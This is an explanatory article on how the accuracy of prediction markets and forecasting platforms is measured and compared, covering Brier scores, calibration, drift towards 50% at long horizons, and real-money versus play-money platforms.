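# How accurate are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and how far can their forecasts about AI be trusted?

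## How is the accuracy of a probability forecast measured?

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms are websites that publish crowd-sourced probabilities for future events, such as the result of an election or the release of a new AI model. Each question has written rules for how it will be settled, or "resolved", as Yes, No or a numerical value once the outcome is clear. Many thousands of questions have resolved, so researchers can compare the published probabilities with what happened.

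Most of the evidence comes from four platforms. Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain, let users trade contracts for money. Manifold users also trade, but with mana, a play currency that can't be converted to cash. Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and whoever wrote it normally decides how it resolves. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the platform publishes the median, with recent forecasts weighted more, as its Community Prediction. It also used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result away from 50%.

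### Why a price can serve as a probability

A Yes contract on Kalshi pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. To a trader who thinks the event has a 75% chance, the contract is worth 75 cents on average, so at a price of 70 cents she should buy and expects to gain 5 cents on each one. A trader who puts the chance at 65% should buy No at 30 cents. The two stakes add up to the $1 that the winner collects, as Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* explains. Trades like these move the price until neither side expects to gain by trading. Roughgarden's Stanford lecture notes, *CS269I*, therefore treat a price of 70 cents as a market probability of 70%.

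Reading a market price as a probability is an approximation. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, recounts the economist Charles Manski's warning that prices need not equal the average belief when traders have different preferences, and later work by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz that found the difference to be small in most cases. The displayed price also depends on the site's rules. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so offers of 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%, a price at which nobody may be willing to trade. If the gap between the offers is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which can be old.

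### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus puts the expected score for picking probabilities at random at 0.33. Some authors add up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every figure. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) does this for Hypermind, a smaller play-money market, so always saying 50% scores 0.5 on its scale.

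The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a sensible-looking rule without this property, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six earns 0.72 on average by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%.

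Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, researchers group forecasts into bins by probability and plot how often the events in each bin happened against the probability they had been given. This plot is called a calibration curve, and for perfect calibration it is a straight diagonal line.

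A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Forecaster B gives 50 of the events a 90% chance, and 45 of them happen. B gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them happen. In each group B has 45 errors of 0.1 and 5 errors of 0.9, so B's Brier score is (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.09. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but B has the better (lower) score because B separates the likely events from the unlikely ones.

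The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two properties. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a group of events, and a share q of them happens. The average squared error in the group is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and the second is what remains even if p is exactly right. Averaging over all the groups, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

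Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution, which here does not mean the settling of a question, is the average squared distance between each group's frequency q and the base rate, the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions and equals the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because it then scores better than always stating the base rate.

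The skill score expresses that comparison as a single number, 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the Brier score of a simple baseline. With A as the baseline, B's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. The table adds Forecaster C, who sorts the events as well as B but gives less extreme probabilities, saying 70% where B says 90% and 30% where B says 10%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
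|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| C: 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

C is badly calibrated but still far more informative than A. For this reason, Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that studies of prediction markets rely too heavily on calibration. A sports market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. One that named outright winners and was wrong about 1% of games would be slightly miscalibrated but extremely useful. Decker is right about comparing forecasters, but calibration still matters to someone who has to make a decision based on a single price of 70%, because they need to know whether events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

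A skill score depends on its baseline. Servan-Schreiber measures skill against chance, which is 50% for a yes/no question. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses the base rate, which is harder to beat when most questions resolve the same way. If only 5% of questions resolve Yes, a Brier score of 0.04 gives a skill score of 0.84 against chance and 0.16 against the base rate.

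The result also depends a little on where the bins begin and end, since forecasts of 61% and 69% may land in the same bin. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that the exact form of the split is still disputed after half a century, though everyone agrees on what the three parts mean. Its own version recalibrates the forecasts and measures miscalibration by how much the score improves. For C, the improvement is 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04, the same as in the table.

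### Correcting a miscalibrated price

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. If C's 70% forecasts come true 90% of the time, a reader who knows this can simply read 70% as 90%. Nothing comparable would help with A. The standard correction is the formula

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), the odds. Researchers fit a and b to past prices and outcomes by logistic regression. The number a captures a lean towards Yes or No: with a = −0.2, a price of 50% means about 45%. The number b is the recalibration slope. If b is 1 and a is 0, prices need no correction. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, a fault called underconfidence, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

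With a = 0 and b = 1.32, the average slope that Le finds on Kalshi more than a month before resolution, a price of 70% corresponds to a probability of about 75%. The price has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a logit of 0.847. Multiplying the logit by 1.32 gives 1.118, which converts back to about 75%. By the same arithmetic, 30% becomes 25% and 50% stays at 50%. With a slope of 0.8, a price of 70% would correspond to only about 66%. Le's slopes come from trades priced between 5 and 95 cents, so they are a poor guide to a contract at 2 cents.

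### Two other scores

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so 0 is perfect and everything else is negative. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

When a forecast gives a whole distribution for a numerical question, it can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This is the average Brier score over every yes/no question of the form "will the value be at most x?" If the question's range runs from 0 to 1, the CRPS is ∫(F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability that the value is at most x. A perfect forecast again scores 0. An uninformed forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range scores between 0.08 and 0.33, depending on the outcome, so the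 0.25 benchmark for yes/no questions doesn't apply.

Metaculus bases its users' scores on the log score. Its Baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A user who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points for forecasting 80%, but only 21 for forecasting 90%. The Peer score compares each user with everyone else on the same question, so an easy question gives nobody an advantage.

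### How a headline number misleads

In August 2026 Kalshi released a study of 2.3 million bets on its site that used the Brier score to show how precise its prices are. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* presents the study as part of the company's pitch to Wall Street. A score like this can be correct and still be a poor guide to how good the forecasts are.

Easy questions lower a Brier score. If 5% of events happen, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, about half of Forecaster B's 0.09, without knowing anything about any particular event. Hard questions raise the score. Someone who correctly gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance still scores 0.25, and Metaculus has pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does poorly on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. The mix of topics alone can change a platform's average considerably.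 Kalshi's Brier score on one set of 183 markets improves from 0.199 to 0.151 when Servan-Schreiber reweights the topics to match Hypermind's. A skill score against the base rate partly corrects for these differences, but two sets of questions can have the same base rate and differ greatly in how predictable they are. The cleanest comparison uses matched questions, which ask about the same event under equivalent rules on two or more platforms.

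The timing of a forecast also affects its score, because a price taken just before resolution often reflects an outcome that is nearly settled. An analysis of 7,661 resolved Polymarket markets, with data from April 2026, found a Brier score of 0.025 a day before resolution and 0.042 thirty days before. Only about 2,000 of the markets had enough price history for comparisons across time. Both scores are far below the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, but any platform would score well on a market about a football match that is almost over. Most of the bins in the middle of the probability range held fewer than 50 markets. The bin around 70% held 29, of which 28 resolved Yes. If the 29 were independent and each had a 70% chance of resolving Yes, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so chance is not a very good explanation. However, markets about the same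 event tend to resolve together, so the 29 markets provide less evidence than 29 independent observations would.

Averaging a market's price over its whole life does not reliably solve the timing problem, because the average can be miscalibrated even if every single price was calibrated. Suppose a market on whether a coin will land heads stands at 50% for an hour before the toss and at 100% or 0% for an hour after it. The price is right at every moment, but the average is 75% if the coin lands heads and 25% if it lands tails. Events with an average price of 75% therefore happen every time, and the market looks badly underconfident. Averaging the scores instead, as Metaculus does, avoids this problem because each forecast is scored as it stood at the time.

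Using the price at the midpoint of a market's life is better than averaging prices, but it has a subtler version of the same flaw. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the deadline. The midpoint therefore falls earlier in markets that resolve Yes, when more time remained and the price was probably higher. Nobody could have known at the time which moment would be the midpoint. When a question resolves early, Metaculus gives a score of zero for each day between resolution and the planned closing date.

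Finally, near-identical contracts can dominate a sample. In one dataset of 347,373 Kalshi markets, 305,064 were in the band from 45% to 50%, most of them short recurring contracts that are close to a coin flip by design. Servan-Schreiber finds an average calibration error of 1.6 percentage points for Kalshi with that band and 0.7 points without it. Polymarket has a smaller cluster in the same band, 2,309 of 9,222 markets, but removing it raises the error from 2.0 points to 2.6. The band would distort a Brier score more. If Kalshi's other 42,309 markets scored an excellent 0.10, the average over the whole set would still be about 0.23. Counting trades instead of markets changes the mix again, since two thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data are bets on sports.

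## How well calibrated are the platforms, and does it last over long horizons?

Overall, events on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus happen about as often as the published probabilities imply. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead published the largest check so far in PNAS in October 2026. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years, in twelve subject areas and at horizons from a few hours to several years. Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which reports that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, across the platforms and in many of the subject areas. The abstract doesn't rank the platforms.

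According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), forecasts were already well calibrated (Murphy's "reliability") after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't (Murphy's "resolution"). On this basis, the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggests that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Early calibration is weak evidence for that, since a forecaster who always states the base rate is also well calibrated. The quarter mark may also have the same flaw as the midpoint. If a contract's life is measured up to its actual resolution, the mark falls earlier in contracts that resolve early.

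The study did find that the platforms systematically overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections. Pooling events can hide errors like these because they can cancel out. If half the events priced at 30% happen 20% of the time and the other half happen 40% of the time, the pooled frequency is 30%, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

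### Where the errors are

Le breaks the error down by topic and horizon, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The average recalibration slope on Kalshi rises from 0.99 in the last hour before resolution to 1.32 more than a month ahead, which means that prices far from resolution are too close to 50%. The table gives the Kalshi slopes for each topic at five of Le's nine horizons.

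| Topic | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Entertainment markets, at 0.96 more than a month out, don't show the drift towards 50% that Le describes as common to all markets. Sports prices are close to right in about the last week before a game, but earlier prices are nearly as compressed as political ones.

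Kalshi's political prices stand out at almost every horizon for being too close to 50%. More than a month before resolution, their slope is 1.73, so a price of 70% corresponds to a probability of about 81%. Polymarket's political prices have the same problem to a lesser degree, with an average slope of 1.31 in the first version of Le's paper and 1.45 in the revision. Politics also stands out on a measure that doesn't rely on fitting slopes. Weighted by the number of contracts traded, Kalshi's political prices miss the observed frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 points for the other five topics.

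Those same political prices have the best Brier score of the six topics, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. Their resolution of 0.147, compared with 0.063 for sports, more than makes up for their poor calibration. Political markets are thus a real example of Forecaster C. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term of 0.024 and lower their score to about 0.095. Part of the gap with sports probably comes from the events rather than the traders, because many elections are easier to predict than a game between two good teams.

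Slopes vary too much among political contracts to apply 1.73 to every distant political price, though. They range from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, depending on the horizon, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. Le's political trades on Kalshi also come from only about 850 separate events. Trades on the same event win or lose together, and when Le accounts for this, the standard errors of the slopes are around 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent. Topic, horizon and trade size together account for 87.3% of the variation in the slopes if the slopes are treated as exact, but only 45.6% once their uncertainty is included. The model also predicts slopes poorly for a topic left out of the fit. Technology isn't one of the six topics, so Le's figures provide no direct correction for it.

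Weather contracts have the opposite fault at short range. In the last hour, one priced at 70% corresponds to a probability of about 64%, but weather prices are still informative. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, combines the prices of Kalshi's temperature contracts into a forecast of the next day's high in seven American cities. After an hour of trading, the forecast's typical error (root-mean-square error) was about 10% smaller than that of the National Blend of Models, the most accurate public forecast in the comparison. The market forecast was more accurate in six of the seven cities. These findings are compatible because a forecast can be centred on the right temperature and still give too little probability to the temperatures around it. They also cover different times, and Le's weather slopes are much closer to 1 a day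 ahead than in the final hours.

*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, finds a smaller error on Polymarket as a whole. It covers 188,509 markets that resolved between November 2022 and December 2025, with about 1.9 million daily prices. The overall slope is 1.112, so a price of 70% corresponds to a probability of about 72%. The skill score is 0.398 overall and ranges from 0.264 for sports to 0.565 for politics, the same ranking as in Le's Brier scores. Prices are too close to 50% in every topic, and more so at longer horizons.

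The thesis also accounts for the fact that markets on the same event aren't independent. It re-estimates the slope many times on random samples that include or leave out all of an event's markets together. The main result holds, but the error at two of the horizons is statistically significant only if each market is counted as separate evidence. The same caution applies to the PNAS study, whose million forecasts cover far fewer than a million independent outcomes.

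The favourite-longshot bias, the overpricing of unlikely outcomes and underpricing of likely ones, costs traders the most at the extreme prices that Le leaves out. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan study more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and find that people who buy at under 10 cents lose over 60% of their money. At a 60% loss, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2% of the time. The researchers explain the bias by distinguishing "makers", who post an offer and wait, from "takers", who accept an existing offer. Someone convinced that an outsider will win tends to pay the posted price at once, while the maker on the other side has chosen a price that leaves a margin. Takers therefore do worse than makers, and the trades that set the price of a longshot come disproportionately from the people most optimistic about it.

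Money isn't necessary for the bias, which also appears on Metaculus, where nobody buys or sells anything. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, an undated blog post, sorts Metaculus forecasts into bins five percentage points wide and finds that users overestimate the chance of very unlikely events and underestimate the chance of nearly certain ones. The post explains this pattern with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people give small probabilities too much weight when judging risk.

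Compression towards 50% may partly explain why the PNAS study found conflict events overestimated. Most wars, invasions and ceasefires that people ask about don't happen by the deadline. With a slope of 1.32, an event with a true probability of 5% trades at nearly 10%, so the average price will be too high when most events are unlikely. Compression can't explain the election result. Fewer than half of the political markets in Le's data resolve Yes, so compression should make their average price too high as well, but the PNAS study found election events underestimated. The two datasets weight markets and define the category differently, which may be enough to explain the mismatch.

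### Why long-dated prices drift towards 50%

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that the favourite-longshot bias grows with the time left until a contract expires. They attribute this to traders having to leave their stake with the exchange until the question resolves. If the exchange pays no interest, a small profit from betting against a mispriced contract isn't worth the wait.

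Suppose an event is all but impossible and its Yes contract trades at 3 cents with a year to go. A trader can buy No for 97 cents and collect $1 a year later, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, the same 97 cents would grow to almost $1.01 with no risk. So the trader leaves the contract alone, and the price stays at 3 cents, which implies a 3% chance, even though everyone may agree that the event won't happen. At that interest rate, betting against an impossible event pays less than the savings account whenever Yes trades below about 3.8 cents for a one-year contract, 18 cents for a five-year contract and 32 cents for a ten-year contract. Prices of near-certain events can stay below 100% by the same amounts for the same reason.

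Interest on open positions removes most of this obstacle. Kalshi began paying it in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a reward of about 4% a year for holding positions in selected long-dated markets. At that rate, the trader in the example earns about 7% instead of 3%, which is a reason to buy No and push the price of Yes down. Long-dated prices near 0% or 100% are therefore more trustworthy in markets that pay interest.

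Tied-up money can't be the whole explanation. Many of the Kalshi trades Le studied took place after the exchange began to pay interest, and the drift is there anyway. Lost interest also explains mispricing much better at extreme prices than in the middle of the range. If a contract at 70 cents has a 75% chance, a buyer can expect a return of 7%, while the interest forgone over two months at 4% a year is only about 0.7%. A trader might still stay away because the bet is risky or because she isn't sure the price is wrong, but the lost interest would hardly deter her.

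Le suggests a different cause for political markets, where confident partisans place large bets on both sides and pull the price towards the middle. On Kalshi, the slope for political trades is 1.74 when they exceed 100 contracts and 1.19 when they are for a single contract. Sports markets show no such gap, which is consistent with this explanation. But the political gap on Polymarket is not statistically significant once Le allows for trades in the same market moving together, so partisanship is at best a partial explanation.

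Combining opinions can also produce a forecast that is too close to 50%, which matters most for Metaculus. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds to get 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%, but the average and the median of the two forecasts are still 70%. The gap closes as the event approaches and the evidence becomes public. This gap is a standard reason to push a combined forecast away from 50%, as the Metaculus Prediction did. The adjustment works only if forecasters hold different evidence. If both people had read the same article, 70% would be right.

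Some of the compression may just reflect traders who are slow to learn from other sources. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no better than statistical election forecasts for most of the 2026 US midterm race. They did better only near Election Day, when the polls behind those forecasts were out of date.

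### Horizons of a year or more

Little of this evidence covers long horizons. Le's longest horizon category is "more than a month", which groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have a year left. The Princeton thesis's price data spans about three years. The PNAS study includes forecasts made years ahead, but its main result pools them with forecasts from a much wider range of horizons.

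One wrong forecast can also easily distort a long-range record with few questions. A 90% forecast that turns out wrong has a squared error of 0.81, which adds 0.10 to the average Brier score over 8 questions.

The way a researcher selects questions can do as much harm. For example, a filter that keeps only markets that stayed open for a full year removes every market where the event happened in the first few months. The remaining markets resolve No more often than anyone could have expected at the start, so their early prices look too high. A filter on the final number of traders could have the opposite effect, because surprising events attract traders.

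Even without such filters, the long-range questions that have resolved so far are a skewed sample. A question such as "Will X happen by 2040?" can resolve early only as Yes. If X hasn't happened by 2026, the question is still open, so studies of resolved questions don't include it.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that in 2020 a platform published 100 questions of this kind and correctly gave each a 40% chance, so 40 of the events will happen by 2040, at a steady two a year. By the end of 2026, about 14 questions have resolved, all as Yes. A researcher who checks the resolved questions finds that events given a 40% chance happened 100% of the time. The Brier score for those questions is 0.36, worse than always saying 50%, although the forecasts had no error. The score for all 100 questions, 0.24, won't be known until 2040. Questions about whether something will last, such as "Will this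 treaty still be in force in 2040?", have the reverse problem, because they can resolve early only as No.

The remedy is to include a question only after its original deadline has passed, even if it resolved earlier. Very few long-range questions meet that condition. Metaculus opened in 2015, Polymarket in 2020, and Kalshi and Manifold in 2021, so only Metaculus could have a ten-year question whose deadline has passed.

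## Which platforms are more accurate, and does real money help?

Platforms' forecasts for the same event mostly differ little in accuracy, and no platform is the most accurate on every topic. Accurate forecasts don't seem to require real money, although money may help where good information is hard to find.

### Why the questions have to match

The platforms ask very different questions. For this reason, wasabipesto's *Calibration City*, a funding proposal for a website that tracks their accuracy, calls it unfair to compare their overall calibration scores directly.

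Comparing platforms on matched questions solves this problem and also removes some of the luck. If an event's true probability is q and a platform says p, the platform's expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for every platform that asks the question, so the expected difference between two platforms' scores depends only on how far each forecast is from q.

Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many questions. Suppose the true probability is 75%, and one platform gives 75% while another gives 70%. The better platform's expected lead is 0.05², or 0.0025, but on a single question it finishes 0.0275 ahead if the event happens and 0.0725 behind if it doesn't. It would take about 1,200 independent questions of this kind for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. The matched comparisons below all use far fewer questions, so "no significant difference"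 rules out only a large gap.

### The arguments for real money and play money

The chance to win real money gives people a reason to do research and to trade on private information. Those who stake the most move the price the most. Economists have proposed that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price, whatever the average trader believes, an idea known as the marginal-trader hypothesis.

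Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analyzed trading records that Kalshi supplied from the month before the 2024 US election. Users who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

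The argument for play money is that nobody can buy influence. Hypermind gives all its users the same starting sum and no refills, so bad forecasters run out of money and good ones gain influence over the price. On an exchange without a cap on stakes, a rich newcomer can outweigh thousands of better forecasters. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a trader known as Théo held $42 million in election bets on Polymarket in 2024, all on a Republican win. His bets show how much influence money can buy, but because he was right, they don't show that it made the price less accurate.

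### Tests of play money

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to use prediction markets for geopolitical forecasting, but an outcry in Congress soon ended the project. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), Servan-Schreiber recalls that some of the project's defenders, including the economist Justin Wolfers, argued that the forecasts needed real money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues then ran an experiment comparing TradeSports, a real-money exchange, with NewsFutures, a play-money market, on American football games in the 2003–2004 season (*Prediction Markets*, 2004).

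The play-money market did as well as the real-money one, and both did very well compared with individual people. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that real money was better at motivating research, play money was better at giving weight to good forecasters, and the two effects cancelled out. But the league's regular season had only 256 games, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Football also offers little scope for private research, because so much information about the teams is public.

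Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on non-sports events. One would expect this if real money helps mainly by rewarding research, but differences in the sites' users or trading rules could also explain it.

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold uses real money, so comparing them shows how much those other differences can matter. A Metaculus employee analysed 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. While both versions were open, the average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The gap is statistically significant if the questions are independent, but they may not be, because many were about the war in Ukraine. The bot's operator had also picked the questions by personal preference from the sort that interest Metaculus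 users.

Metaculus usually had many more forecasters on these questions, and some of the Manifold markets had gone stale. A student comparing Polymarket with Manifold for an undergraduate thesis found the same problem in an early sample of about 100 matched pairs, where some of the biggest disagreements came from Manifold markets that had attracted little attention and stayed mispriced for a while. The student planned to compare log scores on at least 150 pairs, using prices from a week before resolution. Manifold traders gave a 55% chance that the test would find Polymarket significantly more accurate.

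The way a market matches trades also affects accuracy when few people take part. *Crowd Prediction Systems* describes a comparison of two market designs with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. One was an order book, like those on Kalshi and Polymarket, where a trade happens only when a buyer and a seller accept the same price. The other used an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade, so a trader can correct a wrong price without waiting for someone to take the other side. The market maker produced more accurate prices, especially on questions that were new or had few traders. Manifold also uses an automated market maker, so its markets with few traders would probably be even less accurate with an order book.

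### Matching all four platforms

The largest effort to match markets on the same event is Brier.fyi, the successor to Calibration City. By mid-2025 it had linked 931 markets from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, covering at most 465 events, since each event needs at least two markets. wasabipesto reported that Kalshi led by only a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on science. A month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 percentage points of the correct answer, which means a Brier score of 0.09 or better.

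Servan-Schreiber reproduces newer Brier.fyi scores, from mid-2026, for two of the platforms. These scores use the price at the midpoint of each market's life. The market counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the percentages in that report.

| Topic | Polymarket score | Polymarket markets | Kalshi score | Kalshi markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 0.163 | 158 | 0.161 | 90 |
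| Economy | 0.125 | 18 | 0.073 | 13 |
| Sports | 0.252 | 28 | 0.336 | 22 |
| Science, technology and health | 0.103 | 28 | 0.192 | 37 |
| Other | 0.173 | 26 | 0.300 | 22 |
| All topics | 0.165 | 259 | 0.199 | 183 |

The two platforms are almost level on elections and geopolitics, the only topic with a large number of markets. The gaps on other topics are based on a few dozen markets at most, so a handful of upsets could reverse them. The columns also don't cover the same events, because the data include a Polymarket question if any other platform, not necessarily Kalshi, has a close counterpart.

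The same report puts Hypermind's score at 0.119, better than Polymarket's or Kalshi's. Reweighting the topics to match Hypermind's brings Polymarket to 0.155 and Kalshi to 0.151, though Kalshi's reweighted score depends heavily on about 13 economic markets. Hypermind's questions also come from different years and aren't matched with the other platforms' questions. Servan-Schreiber, who runs Hypermind, concludes only that its accuracy is very likely in the same range as theirs.

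The report may make Hypermind look more accurate than it is, because it scores each outcome in the 447 markets with three or more outcomes as a separate yes/no forecast. This gives uninformed forecasts better scores. In a market with six outcomes, giving each a one-in-six chance earns an average Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast on a yes/no question. The effect is probably small, because Hypermind's 694 two-outcome markets score about 0.125 on their own, although that figure averages scores over each market's life instead of using the midpoint.

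Lopsided questions don't explain the result either. About 62% of Hypermind's yes/no markets resolved No, so always forecasting the base rate would score 0.236, while Hypermind scored 0.111. This is good evidence that a market can forecast well with very small financial rewards. Hypermind's best traders have shared €72,000 in prizes over 12 years, or about €63 for each market in the study.

### Capped and uncapped stakes in the 2024 election

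If large bets distort prices, an exchange that limits them should be more accurate. PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract, while Kalshi and Polymarket have much looser limits. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* compared these exchanges across more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. According to its abstract, as quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

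These percentages don't show that PredictIt's prices were better. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the measure as directional accuracy, meaning that a market counts as correct if its favourite wins. A perfectly calibrated exchange would score 67% if its favourites all traded at 67%, and 93% if they all traded at 93%. The exchanges listed different markets, so PredictIt may have had more one-sided contests.

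Kalshi's objection is less convincing. Its head of media relations, Jack Such, told DL News that calibration is "the true way to measure accuracy" and that Kalshi is almost perfect by that standard. But calibration is only one part of accuracy, and Le found that Kalshi's political prices are its worst calibrated.

Clinton replied that the study wasn't mainly about accuracy. Similar contracts consistently had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price move one day tended to reverse the next. Clinton and Huang take this as a sign that traders were reacting to each other more than to political news.

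Crane and Strumpf compare the exchanges on the same contests and get the opposite ranking for the national presidential race. Over the last month, the average daily Brier score was 0.166 for Polymarket, 0.185 for Kalshi and 0.219 for PredictIt. But these scores depend on a single outcome, Trump's win, which had an average price of 59.5% on Polymarket, about 57% on Kalshi and about 53% on PredictIt. If Harris had won, the same prices would have scored about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.28, and PredictIt would have come first.

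Other contests provide more evidence about Polymarket and Kalshi:

| Contests | Number | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, battleground states | 7 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| President, all states and separate districts | 56 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Senate | 19 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Governor | 9 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| House districts on both exchanges | 16 | 0.229 | 0.223 |

Polymarket's lead in the battleground states has the same weakness as its national lead, because Trump won all seven. In the other groups the gap is less than 0.01. PredictIt listed only two of the battleground states and two of the Senate races. It scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 in those states and 0.119 to Kalshi's 0.117 in those Senate races. Four contests are too few to tell whether capping stakes helps or hurts accuracy.

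Crane and Strumpf see better evidence for the value of money in the 24 House districts that Kalshi listed. Those markets attracted only $236,000 in total and did worse than FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model, scoring 0.241 against 0.192. In the presidential and Senate races, which attracted far more money, Kalshi beat every poll-based model. But the House markets had been open for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell whether low stakes or a bad week explains the result.

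Traders can also copy prices from other sites, which makes it harder to tell how much real money improves accuracy. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the same election and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery, the process by which new information enters prices, to Polymarket and the betting exchange Betfair. Play-money traders can look up those prices for free, so a play-money market that is as accurate as Polymarket may be accurate partly because other people bet real money elsewhere.

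### Expert forecasters and AI systems

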